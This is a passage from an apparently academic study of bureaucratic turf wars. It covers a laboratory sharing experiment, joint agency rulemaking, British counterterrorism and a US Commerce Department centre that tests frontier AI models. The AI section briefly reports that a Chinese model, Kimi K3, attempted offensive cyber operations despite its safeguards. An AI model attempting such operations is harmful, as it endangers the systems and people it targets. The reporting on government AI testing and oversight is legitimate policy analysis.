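Every task in Ting's model belongs to exactly one agency, so nobody has to decide whether to share. Herrera and colleagues published a model of that decision in 2017. It has two players, and one of them, the originator, starts with jurisdiction over a project. The originator can keep the project, hand it to the other player, or share it. Whoever has jurisdiction then decides whether to work on it.

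Working has a fixed cost. A player who works produces an amount equal to their productivity, which both players know, and a player who doesn't work produces nothing. Both players benefit from the total output, even if only one of them had jurisdiction. There is also a prize that grows with total output. A player with sole jurisdiction is certain to win it. If they share, each player's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between their own output and the other's. An originator who produces 0.75 alongside a partner who produces 0.95 therefore has a 40 per cent chance.

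Sharing usually raises output but puts the prize at risk. Herrera and colleagues call it a turf war when the originator keeps the work and does it, although sharing would have left the two players better off in total. Neither player in the model values independence, has a mission or dislikes the other.

When the partner is good at the job, an originator's willingness to share can fall and then rise again as its own productivity increases. A weak originator shares because it could not do the job profitably alone and benefits from the partner's output. A strong originator shares because two equally productive players produce twice as much as one, so half of the joint prize is worth as much as the whole prize from working alone. An originator of middling ability has the most reason to keep the project, because it can do the job alone but would probably lose the prize to the partner if it shared.

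Collaboration can rise and then fall as the prize for winning grows. If the prize is small, working may not be worth the effort for either player. A larger prize makes both players willing to work, and the originator then gains by bringing the partner in. But if nearly all the reward depends on winning, a middling originator does better by shutting the partner out.

In the laboratory test, whether a middling originator would earn more by sharing or by working alone depended on the prize's share of the rewards. Total rewards were always 380 points per unit of output, and working cost 220 points. The partner's productivity was 0.95, and the middling originator's was 0.75. When the prize made up 80 per cent of the rewards, this originator would net about 51 points by sharing and 37 by working alone. When the prize made up 95 per cent, sharing would bring 42 points and working alone 58. Keeping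 the project would then earn the originator 16 more points but reduce the pair's combined earnings from 206 points to 65.

### The experiment

Herrera and colleagues ran the test at a Columbia University laboratory in the autumn of 2013, with 192 subjects in 24 groups of eight. Each subject played 60 rounds. In every round, the computer paired people at random within their group and assigned one member of each pair to be the originator. Subjects did not know whom they were playing with, so they had little chance to build trust or take revenge.

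The instructions described an "investment opportunity" and did not mention agencies or turf. The partner always had the high productivity of 0.95, while the originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The prize made up 15, 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the rewards, so there were twelve combinations. When two subjects shared a project, they divided the prize according to their chances of winning it, which limited the effect of attitudes to risk on the results. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid everyone for it, at $10 per 100 points. Subjects earned $23.32 on average, including $5 for showing up.

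The approximate percentages of originators who chose to share were as follows:

| Originator's productivity | Prize 15% of rewards | Prize 50% | Prize 80% | Prize 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.55) | 74 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Middling (0.75) | 81 | 52 | 89 | 15 |
| High (0.95) | 87 | 94 | 94 | 91 |

The model predicts a turf war in only one of the twelve combinations, where a middling originator faces the largest prize. In that combination, 84 per cent of originators kept the project for themselves, compared with no more than 9 per cent in each of the other eleven.

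The lower sharing rates at a prize of 50 per cent have a different cause. Many low and middling originators handed the project to their partner, although the model predicts that they would share it and leave the partner to do the work. The mistake lost them very few points. A middling originator would have 205 points after sharing and 200 after handing the project over, including the 110 points that everyone received at the start of a round.

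Subjects were also somewhat more cooperative than the model predicts. With the smallest prize, no subject stood to gain by working, but some worked anyway, especially those with high productivity.

The turf wars reduced earnings. In that one combination, pairs earned on average 31 per cent of the most any pair in the experiment could earn. Pairs with a less able originator earned more under the same prize, because the originator let the partner do the job. An overseer who judged originators only by ability could therefore choose the wrong one. In an earlier version of the paper, Herrera and colleagues point out that collaboration sometimes requires giving the project to the less able player first.

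### What this means for Wilson's claim

The experiment shows that people will refuse to share even when sharing would pay them more and they have no independence to defend. Businesses seem to have the same problem. When Pepsico owned Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC, it ran them as competing divisions, and their managers rarely talked to each other for fear of giving away trade secrets. Herrera and colleagues cite an estimate that this cost the company $100 million a year in lost savings on things like joint purchasing.

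This weakens one test of Wilson's claim, which relied on the assumption that a budget maximiser would readily share core work for enough money. If Congress gives next year's money to whichever agency performed better, a budget maximiser with a capable rival may want sole control, just as an agency that prizes autonomy would. The DEA's regional directors were in roughly this position when they withheld informants from one another.

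We need to know how overseers divide the credit before we can use such a refusal as evidence for autonomy. If they credit both agencies for the joint result and the partner is competent, the model predicts that an executive who cares only about output and rewards will share the task or hand it over. An executive who still refuses probably values control for its own sake or distrusts the partner. If the winner gets nearly all the credit, a refusal is much weaker evidence for autonomy.

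But the model does not rule out Wilson's explanation. Herrera and colleagues say the prize could be a promotion, a bonus or public recognition, and Wilson's executive might value such a prize for the autonomy that prestige brings. The experimenters used money as the prize because they could measure and vary it, so the experiment does not show what agency heads compete for.

Some of the model's results also depend on its details. If the prize doesn't grow with output, turf wars begin at lower levels of ability, because even a poor performer can keep the whole prize by working alone. If neither player knows the other's productivity, the less able originators refuse to share. So there is little reason to expect middling agencies in particular to guard their turf. The finding that heavy rewards for beating a partner discourage sharing is more robust.

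Volunteers at a university, probably mostly students, can tell us only so much about agency heads. The subjects had no staff, no mission and no committee to answer to, and nobody would remember the next day who had kept a project. They could see every payoff on a screen, whereas an executive must guess how Congress will assign credit. They also met a new partner at random each round, while the FBI and DEA dealt with each other for decades and had time to build trust and accumulate grievances.

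The experiment includes some choices between control and money. In many rounds the originator would have earned fewer points by keeping the project, and few originators kept it. But the subjects had nothing of their own to protect. The investment was anonymous and lasted a single round, and giving it up left their work, colleagues and reputation unchanged. If they had had something to protect, the same choices might count against Wilson.

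The subjects also couldn't be ordered to share. Herrera and colleagues assume that no outside authority can force the originator to do so, since otherwise there would be no problem to study. This is often realistic, because an overseer may not notice that an agency has withheld an informant or a lead. Putting rivals in the same organization doesn't necessarily help either, and they mention the long rivalry between the CIA's operations and analysis branches. They suggest that an overseer could withhold the prize from everyone if performance falls below some standard, much as a company might threaten to hire an outsider instead of promoting from within. An originator who can't meet the standard alone would then need the partner. But some players might stop working if they thought the standard couldn't be met.

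## Agencies that chose to work together: joint rules and British counterterrorism

Wilson advised executives to be wary of joint ventures with other agencies, and the drug task forces of the FBI and the DEA showed why. Yet between 1997 and 2016, American agencies issued almost 3,000 joint rules, which are binding regulations that two or more agencies write together. In *Executive coalition building*, the political scientist Napolio (2023) argues that they usually did so by choice, to protect their autonomy. If he is right, the desire for autonomy sometimes leads agencies to work together, although Wilson expected it to discourage them from doing so.

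### How often Congress makes agencies share

Few agencies have the exclusive jurisdiction that Wilson's executives want. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, find that agencies' responsibilities overlap or are divided in almost every area of American regulation, and distinguish four arrangements. Congress may give two agencies nearly the same job, as when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law. It may divide a field by product. The Food and Drug Administration regulates most food, but the Department of Agriculture handles meat and poultry, and another 13 agencies have a role in food safety. Congress may leave agencies with different missions dependent on each other, as when border agents work on land that the Forest Service manages. Or it may require several agencies to approve the same project, so that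 any of them can block it.

Some of this overlap is an accident of laws that Congress passed at different times. Some of it arises because congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to get a share of any new work. In 2009 the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that a climate bill let the Department of Agriculture, not the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), decide which emission cuts on farms would count. Lawmakers who disagree about a policy may also compromise by giving it to two agencies with different leanings.

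An executive therefore often can't choose between sole control and sharing, because Congress has already given a rival part of the field. The executive can only decide whether to work with that rival or act separately. Wilson's advice is harder to apply in such cases, since refusing to cooperate doesn't make the agency's jurisdiction any more exclusive.

Agencies mostly write their rules alone. The National Archives counted 139 joint rules in 2010, or 3.9 per cent of that year's total. Many of the other rules needed no partner, so the figure doesn't show how often agencies passed up a chance to cooperate.

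Agencies were more clearly reluctant to work together on power lines. A company that wanted to build a long transmission line across federal land needed permission from several agencies. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by the delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the process. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the Obama administration spent months negotiating a new agreement, which set deadlines and named a lead agency for each kind of project. Freeman and Rossi note that agencies sometimes let such agreements languish for years. Courts generally can't enforce them, and an unhappy agency can block one by not cooperating. Signing an agreement and then ignoring it is fairly close to what Wilson advises executives to do.

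But officials do cooperate when they have to give up little to do so. Freeman and Rossi describe career officials from several departments who had been meeting over lunch for 25 years to exchange information and work on common problems, without having to give up control of any decision.

### The car rule of 2010

The best-known joint rule required much more of the agencies. In 2007 the Supreme Court decided that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, including those from cars, under the Clean Air Act. Those car emissions depend heavily on fuel economy, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already regulated. California had its own standards too, so carmakers faced three sets of requirements.

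In May 2009 President Obama announced that the EPA and NHTSA would set their standards together. Their staffs met regularly, often daily, and formed joint technical teams. They had to reconcile two different laws. For instance, NHTSA could let a manufacturer pay fines instead of meeting its standard, but the EPA could not. The agencies resolved this by offering a temporary alternative standard to small-volume manufacturers, some of which had habitually paid the fines. The EPA also adopted NHTSA's limits on how long a company could keep credits it earned by beating the standard.

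The EPA's mission is to protect health and the environment, while NHTSA also has to keep cars safe. NHTSA worried that stricter standards would lead to smaller and more dangerous cars, and the EPA had to answer that concern in a rule issued under its own name. Wilson's executive is supposed to avoid this kind of outside influence on an agency's core work.

However, the agencies did this at the president's urging, so the case is weak evidence about what their executives would have chosen. They also gave up little jurisdiction, because the overlap already existed and each agency kept its own legal authority. Freeman had worked on energy and climate policy in the White House in 2009 and 2010, which may make her account more favourable, but GAO also found that the agencies had worked together unusually closely.

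### How a partner might protect an agency

Napolio studies joint rules that agencies make without such a push. An agency's overseers can punish it for a rule they dislike by calling its head to a hostile hearing, cutting its budget, embarrassing it in public or removing its political appointees. He thinks a partner agency can help in three ways.

A joint rule can signal quality. The president usually knows less than the agency about whether a rule is needed, and has reason to suspect that the agency is exaggerating. Persuading a second agency to join a rule takes time and effort, and should take more if the rule is unnecessary, because the partner would be risking punishment for nothing. A president who sees a joint rule may therefore conclude that it is worth keeping.

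Having a partner also spreads any punishment, because a president determined to punish someone must either divide the penalty between two agencies or accept the political consequences of a larger one. The agencies can pool their knowledge too, which may produce a better rule. A civil servant at a large regulatory agency told Napolio that its joint policies benefited from the partners' expertise, though the process was cumbersome.

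Writing a joint rule takes considerable effort. In one account from his interviews, a working group from both agencies writes a draft, sends it up both chains of command, and meets again to deal with the changes senior officials want. The group repeats this until everyone is satisfied. Joint rules took an average of 21.3 months from proposal to completion, compared with 15 months for single-agency rules.

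An agency that agrees with the president has no reason to accept these drawbacks, since he will probably approve its rule anyway. Disagreeing with him gives an agency a reason, but only if it can find a partner whose views are close enough to its own. So Napolio predicts that joint rules will be most common between agencies that agree with each other and disagree with the president.

### Testing the prediction on 496 pairs of agencies

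To test this, he built a network of agencies from the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, linking two agencies if they had issued at least one joint rule during a presidential term. He counted whole departments and independent agencies, so a rule from two bureaus of the Department of Agriculture did not create a link. The 32 agencies made 496 possible pairs.

His main analysis covers the four presidential terms from 1997 to 2012. The share of pairs that issued a joint rule was about 35 per cent in President Clinton's second term and 38 per cent in President George W. Bush's first, but it fell to 19 per cent in Bush's second term and 6 per cent in Obama's first. Yet the National Archives' count of joint rules rose from 98 in 2008 to 139 in 2010. Both could be true if fewer pairs were writing more rules each, or if many of the additional rules came from bureaus within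 one department. His network therefore measures how widely agencies cooperate rather than how many joint rules they write.

Napolio measured political views through campaign donations. Earlier researchers had estimated each agency's ideology from which members of Congress its employees gave money to and how those members voted, which put agencies on the same scale as presidents. Napolio measured agreement between two agencies by how close their scores were, and disagreement with the president by their average distance from the president's score. The measure is rough because it leaves out employees who don't donate, and because an agency full of Democrats may still agree with a Republican president on a specific issue such as truck brakes.

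The simplest comparison divides the pairs by whether they were above or below average on each measure. The table shows the percentage of pairs in each group that issued a joint rule in a given term.

| | Close to the president | Far from the president |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies close to each other | 20.6 | 30.3 |
| Agencies far from each other | 22.0 | 24.1 |

The group that Napolio expected to cooperate most did so, and the differences among the other three are small enough to be chance.

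He then compared each pair with itself in different terms, which removes the effect of any lasting feature of their relationship. He also controlled for changes in factors such as staffing and the views of Congress and the Supreme Court. For agencies unusually far from the president, a typical increase in agreement with each other raised the chance of a joint rule from 24.5 to 33.3 per cent. He equates this with about 44 more pairs making joint rules per term. That seems too high, because 44 is 8.8 per cent of all 496 pairs, and the effect does not apply to agencies close to the president.

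Agencies were reliably more cooperative only when they agreed with each other and disagreed with the president. Neither condition had a clear effect on its own. This pattern is a fairly specific prediction and would be hard to explain if agencies cooperated just because their work overlapped.

### What the White House did with joint rules

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews many rules before agencies can issue them and can ask for changes. Napolio looked at 8,622 rules and found that OIRA asked for changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to rules from a single agency. OIRA asked for changes to rules with major economic effects more often than to other rules, but that difference was about half as large.

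If the White House treats a joint rule more leniently, working with a partner gives an agency some freedom from its most important overseer. But the comparison doesn't show that the partnership caused the leniency. Agencies may cooperate mainly on rules that nobody objects to. White House staff may also have helped with some joint rules from the start, as they did with several of Obama's energy policies, and so had no changes left to request.

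Napolio also found that OIRA was least likely to want changes when the agencies were moderately far from the president, more likely when they were close to him, and almost certain to want them when they were extremely far away. He takes this as evidence for two of his explanations. Moderately distant agencies can still persuade the president that their rule is good, while extremely distant ones know they can't and cooperate to share the punishment.

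This part of the argument is less convincing. It rests on only 42 observations, each covering one agency in one term. The theory can also accommodate either few or many requests for changes, since it treats few as evidence of a successful signal and many as evidence of shared punishment. It avoids circularity because Napolio specified in advance where on the scale each should occur.

### Whether the agencies had a choice

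The findings would have little bearing on Wilson's claim if someone had ordered the agencies to cooperate. With a lawyer's help, Napolio checked a random sample of 100 joint rules and found that only about 5 per cent came under laws requiring coordination. Given the sample size, the share among all joint rules was probably between 2 and 11 per cent.

That check covers orders from Congress but not from the president, who can demand cooperation by memorandum or by a telephone call that leaves no record. Napolio tried to allow for this by counting the presidential documents that mentioned each agency. Pairs of agencies were slightly less likely to issue joint rules in terms when these documents mentioned them more often, which is not what we would expect if presidential orders were behind most joint rules. Still, he acknowledges that he can't be certain whether any particular coalition was voluntary.

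The share of joint rules that are compulsory may also have risen since the early years of his data. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires financial regulators to write many of their rules together.

### What remains of Wilson's rule

If Napolio is right, agencies seek joint ventures to protect their autonomy. This contradicts Wilson's advice to be wary of such ventures but supports his view that agencies prize autonomy. Wilson treats rivals and intrusive overseers as separate threats to autonomy, but an agency may be able to reduce the president's interference by giving a partner agency a say in the rule. The benefit depends on whether the agency disagrees more with the president or the partner, so Wilson's advice should hold best for an agency on good terms with the president.

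Sharing could also protect an agency in other ways. In a 1991 case, the secretary of labor and a separate review commission read the workplace safety law differently, and the Supreme Court sided with the secretary. Napolio points out that agencies with overlapping authority can avoid such a contest by agreeing beforehand. Cooperating with a rival would then help an agency defend its turf. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can blur the president's lines of control and leave the agencies more insulated from him, somewhat like independent commissions. That benefit comes from Congress's design, however, and does not show that the agencies wanted it.

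Not all of this can be counted as support for Wilson. Napolio inferred officials' motives from a pattern that would look much the same if they simply wanted to get good rules past a hostile president and did not value independence for its own sake. An environmental official who wants cleaner rivers and one who wants autonomy would both look for an ally. To tell these motives apart, we would need cases in which a partner offered to help get the policy through in return for lasting control over it.

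Joint rules also can't show whether executives put autonomy above size. A joint rule usually gives neither agency a larger budget or more staff, so Niskanen's bureaucrat would have little reason to support or oppose it.

Above all, writing one rule together is a much smaller commitment than sharing a task permanently. Each agency keeps its own staff, money and legal powers, and can go back to working alone once the rule is finished. Agencies generally do; 73 per cent of pairs formed a coalition only once. The FBI and the DEA, by contrast, had to share jurisdiction over drugs year after year, and each could lose informants, cases and credit to the other. Wilson's warning seems to apply much more strongly to that kind of sharing than to a single regulation.

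### Why British counterterrorism agencies fought less

Counterterrorism is a harder test because it is a permanent shared task. According to Frank Foley's comparison of how American and British security agencies handle it, the British fought less over turf.

The way Britain divides the work probably explains part of the difference. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, has no power to make arrests. It collects intelligence on suspects, and the police arrest them and prepare cases for court. Neither can finish a typical case alone or easily take over the other's part. The FBI does both jobs, so it overlaps with other intelligence agencies and with large police forces, such as New York's, that collect their own intelligence. An American agency can more often hope to handle a case without its rival. In the laboratory experiment on sharing, the people who sometimes shut their partner out were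 those who could do the job alone.

Britain has had disputes over this boundary. In 1992 the government transferred the lead in gathering intelligence on Irish republican terrorism in Great Britain from the Metropolitan Police to MI5. But ministers could settle the matter themselves. A British government normally controls a majority in Parliament, so an agency that loses the argument with ministers has few other places to appeal. American agencies can appeal to Congress, as the Navy did in 1982 to keep control of sealift.

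Under both explanations, British officials could care about autonomy as much as their American counterparts do. They would still fight less often if they had fewer rivals able to do their work and less chance of winning. Wilson's claim about motives could therefore hold in both countries even if his working rules suit only one. His advice to resist every encroachment makes most sense where an executive can find a committee chairman to take his side.

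The difference between the two countries could have other explanations. Britain is smaller and has far fewer police forces, so senior officials are more likely to know and trust each other. Studying two British agencies whose powers overlap as much as those of the FBI and the DEA would help. If they fought just as hard, the division of work would be the likelier explanation for why British agencies usually get along. If they cooperated anyway, Wilson's account of what executives want would look more specific to the United States.

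## The Commerce Department's AI testing centre

British ministers could settle which agency would lead on Irish republican terrorism, but nobody has settled as clearly which American agency is responsible for testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, comes closest to owning the task. It examines new models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. It has very little autonomy by Wilson's definition, because no statute gives it this work, other agencies now have part of it, and in 2026 the White House removed one of its directors and stopped most of its public reports.

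The Commerce Department created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. Axios (2025) reported that by February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the institute had lost its leader and its staff had no part in a major AI summit in Paris. Later that month, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described planned dismissals at NIST that would gut the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its present name, in use by the end of September 2026, follows Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

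### A flat budget and an empty post

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams, none of which was hiring. Their subjects include cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents.

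Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to establish the centre in law. He announced the plan at a January 2026 hearing, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do this and give the centre $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Until Congress passes such a bill, a commerce secretary could presumably reassign the centre's work about as easily as Lutnick renamed the centre.

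None of this shows what the centre's own leaders want. The public requests for more money have come from legislators, OpenAI, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. The centre has hardly had a director in post long enough to make one. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

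A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In a letter to Lutnick that August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited public reporting that the White House had forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman had been NIST's director for three weeks when he also became the centre's acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

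Caughey and colleagues suggested that one sign of an agency's shared aims is whether its leaders rise from within. Burns came from a company and Raman from a university. Kratsios has told Congress that the centre needs to attract experts for "tours of duty", since most could earn more elsewhere. That may be the only practical way to hire them, but people who expect to leave in two years have less reason to defend their agency's turf than FBI agents who spend their careers at the bureau.

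### Reviews that companies can refuse

Early in the second Trump administration, the centre began working informally with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could help people hack computers or build biological or nuclear weapons, according to CyberScoop. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation. By October the department had managed reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

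These reviews are voluntary, and neither companies nor other parts of government have to act on the results. The centre's tests apparently had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Fall received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But although the centre's own department formally made the decision, Transformer found that it came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

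Transformer also noted that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Britain's larger budget could explain the difference. The American testers may also have reported flaws that the companies chose not to publish, so the comparison is better evidence of how visible the centre's work is than of how competent the centre is.

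### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave much of the responsibility for testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

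The order does not mention the centre. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process. But the NSA's director does not have to consult anyone from Commerce about designating a model.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft that Trump rejected in May. Under the draft, the lead agencies would have consulted NIST's director directly, but the signed version put Lutnick above him. Lutnick may have been protecting his authority over a subordinate. The change may also have been made for consistency, since the order also deals with the NSA and CISA through their cabinet secretaries.

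A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would still test models internally and work with other agencies.

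People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that implementing Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Her reply defends involving several agencies but does not explain why the centre had to stop publishing.

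Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential but asked that the centre work alongside the agency and publish what it could. He argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and cited the centre's reports on security flaws in Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick only a copy, which suggests he thought the decision lay with the first two.

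Despite the pause, in July the centre and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna cited the assessment but complained that the centre had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject it was supposed to study under Trump's own AI plan. The administration could defend treating Kimi K3 differently on security grounds, because anyone could download and test the model, so the report gave away little. But publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses while keeping reports on American models private also suits American companies.

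The administration also kept the rules for the reviews private. In August the White House planned to share its testing framework only with companies that might take part, as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

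### A second reporting line

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays two anonymous officials' explanations from the report. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

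If the Commerce official was right, Lutnick's behaviour counts against Wilson's claim, because he had sole charge of a task and offered two outsiders a share of the control, apparently without getting money or staff in return. But he would have made the offer at about the time the White House removed Burns. Perhaps he was giving up some control to avoid losing all of it, or perhaps the official was describing a defeat as a voluntary offer. Without the correspondence, the episode is weak evidence either way.

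The Associated Press published a slightly different account on 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. As of the end of September, the centre still formally reported to NIST's director. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to oversee than a formal transfer, because there may be no order for a committee to request.

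Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that its findings might be softened to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead described Trump's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his outside science advisers. Neither bears directly on whether the centre's scientists can report a result the White House dislikes. Nobody has produced evidence that an official altered a finding, but most of the centre's reports are private, so outsiders would have trouble detecting a change.

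### How AI testing fits a standards agency

NIST's core mission is measurement, which depends on companies trusting it to help them without regulating them. In 2025 Tony Samp, who leads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Axios that NIST's voluntary AI standards had broad bipartisan support, while its safety institute had drawn criticism. The testing role therefore carried political risks for NIST even before Mythos.

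Part of the centre's work fits its parent agency, NIST, well. One team checks whether AI tests measure what they are meant to, a kind of problem NIST's scientists have long worked on. Another helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards. But some of the centre's other work is closer to intelligence. It measures how well models find and exploit flaws in software, and writes briefings for officials on the capabilities of American and foreign systems.

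Setting measurement standards and testing AI models for dangerous capabilities may require the same skills, but they need different publication rules. Other laboratories can use a standard or check a measurement only if they know the method and the result. A detailed report on how far a model got in designing a pathogen, and where it went wrong, might help someone trying to design one. Some of those results have to stay secret, and an agency that handles secrets will usually want a say in which ones. NIST then loses control over publication, on which much of its reputation depends.

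Security testing also brings in rivals, because judging whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous may take knowledge that only a defence or intelligence agency has. The centre tried to get this knowledge by cooperating with other agencies in a task force it leads. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among the members. The June order gave the NSA, one of these partners, the final decision on which models count as dangerous at hacking.

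The companies are the centre's natural constituency, and Lutnick made it their main point of contact in government. A company has good reason to hand over an unreleased model if the testers will help fix it, but less reason if the same department might use the results to restrict its sales. The controls on Mythos and Fable showed that this was possible. The order rules out a mandatory licence, so a worried company can stop taking part.

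A favourable report can also make enemies, because officials who want more oversight of AI may decide that the centre's tests are too weak. A finding of serious danger annoys the officials who oppose restrictions. Curi describes an administration in which Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, worry about slowing the industry down. A NIST director who followed Wilson's rules would have kept the research on measurement and let someone else test for bioweapons.

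Some members of Congress have noticed the mismatch. The committee's bill calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or to its own office within the department. A move would spare NIST the political risk, but the centre might lose some of the trust it gained from belonging to an agency that does not regulate.

### How the centre came to hold the task

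The centre's leaders may have sought the work, or their superiors may have assigned it. They may also have kept it because nobody else wanted it.

The documents best support the explanation that the institute was assigned its work. Biden directed the department to create it, Lutnick gave it the role of dealing with industry, and Trump's AI plan gave it seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations. When an agency accepts work under orders, as the FBI did with drug cases in 1982, we can infer little about its motives.

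Some evidence also suggests that the centre's leaders wanted the work. They set up the task force with the security agencies, and the informal testing with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that somebody at the centre took the initiative. If they sought this role when no other agency performed it, and expected no extra money, that would support Wilson's claim, because an agency trying to maximise its budget would have little reason to volunteer. But the centre might also have been trying to survive. After the threatened dismissals of early 2025, national security work was probably easier to defend to the new administration than AI safety work. No published memo or testimony shows which motive mattered more.

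A lack of competition best explains why the centre kept the reviews for so long. The reviews brought in little money, and no law required anyone to do them. Other parts of government began to compete seriously for control only after Mythos made the results politically important. Commerce was still managing the reviews in October, four months after the order put three other agencies in charge of the classified tests. Those agencies may not have been ready to take over. The Brennan Center notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

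Wilson advised executives to look for tasks that nobody else performs. The centre's experience suggests that this is safe only if the task stays unimportant or the agency secures a legal claim to it before rivals arrive.

### Whether White House control is a loss

Some argue that the centre belongs closer to the president. Wilson's observation that executives want autonomy does not show that they should have it. If a new model can help attackers shut down a power grid, the public will reasonably hold the president responsible, so he needs to know what the testers found and to coordinate the response. He may also have good reason to keep the details secret. An independent research unit could make coordination and secrecy harder by publishing too much, or by defending its own part of the task against agencies that know more.

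The centre might gain influence as well. Its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision on Mythos and Fable, and supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that access to the White House could bring prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios, one of the two officials who would supervise the centre's leaders, has told Congress that it needs more money. Caughey and colleagues treat the ability to act on one's aims as part of autonomy, and by that standard a unit has little autonomy to lose if nobody uses its findings.

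These are good arguments for giving the White House the results quickly and keeping dangerous details out of public reports, but they do not justify hiding the general rules of the review or removing a scientist partly because of his former employer, if that is what happened to Burns. The reviews are useful to the public only if people believe the testers would report bad news about a company the president favours.

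In Britain, too, the head of government has close links with the testers. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, yet companies regularly credit the institute with finding flaws in their models. This suggests that testers can work closely with a head of government and still have their findings reach the public, though Britain is only one country and the companies choose which flaws to disclose.

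## Frontier AI across defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence

Commerce's testing centre examines new models for several kinds of danger, but other agencies know more about most of those dangers. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists can tell whether a model's advice on building one would work. The NSA, the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications, can judge how well a model hacks. CISA, part of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies, utilities and hospitals defend their computers. Intelligence analysts follow what foreign governments do with AI, and the armed forces want to use it themselves.

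Wilson's rules therefore predict that each agency will want the part of frontier AI closest to its existing work, preferably without a partner, and will avoid the rest.

### Predictions and record

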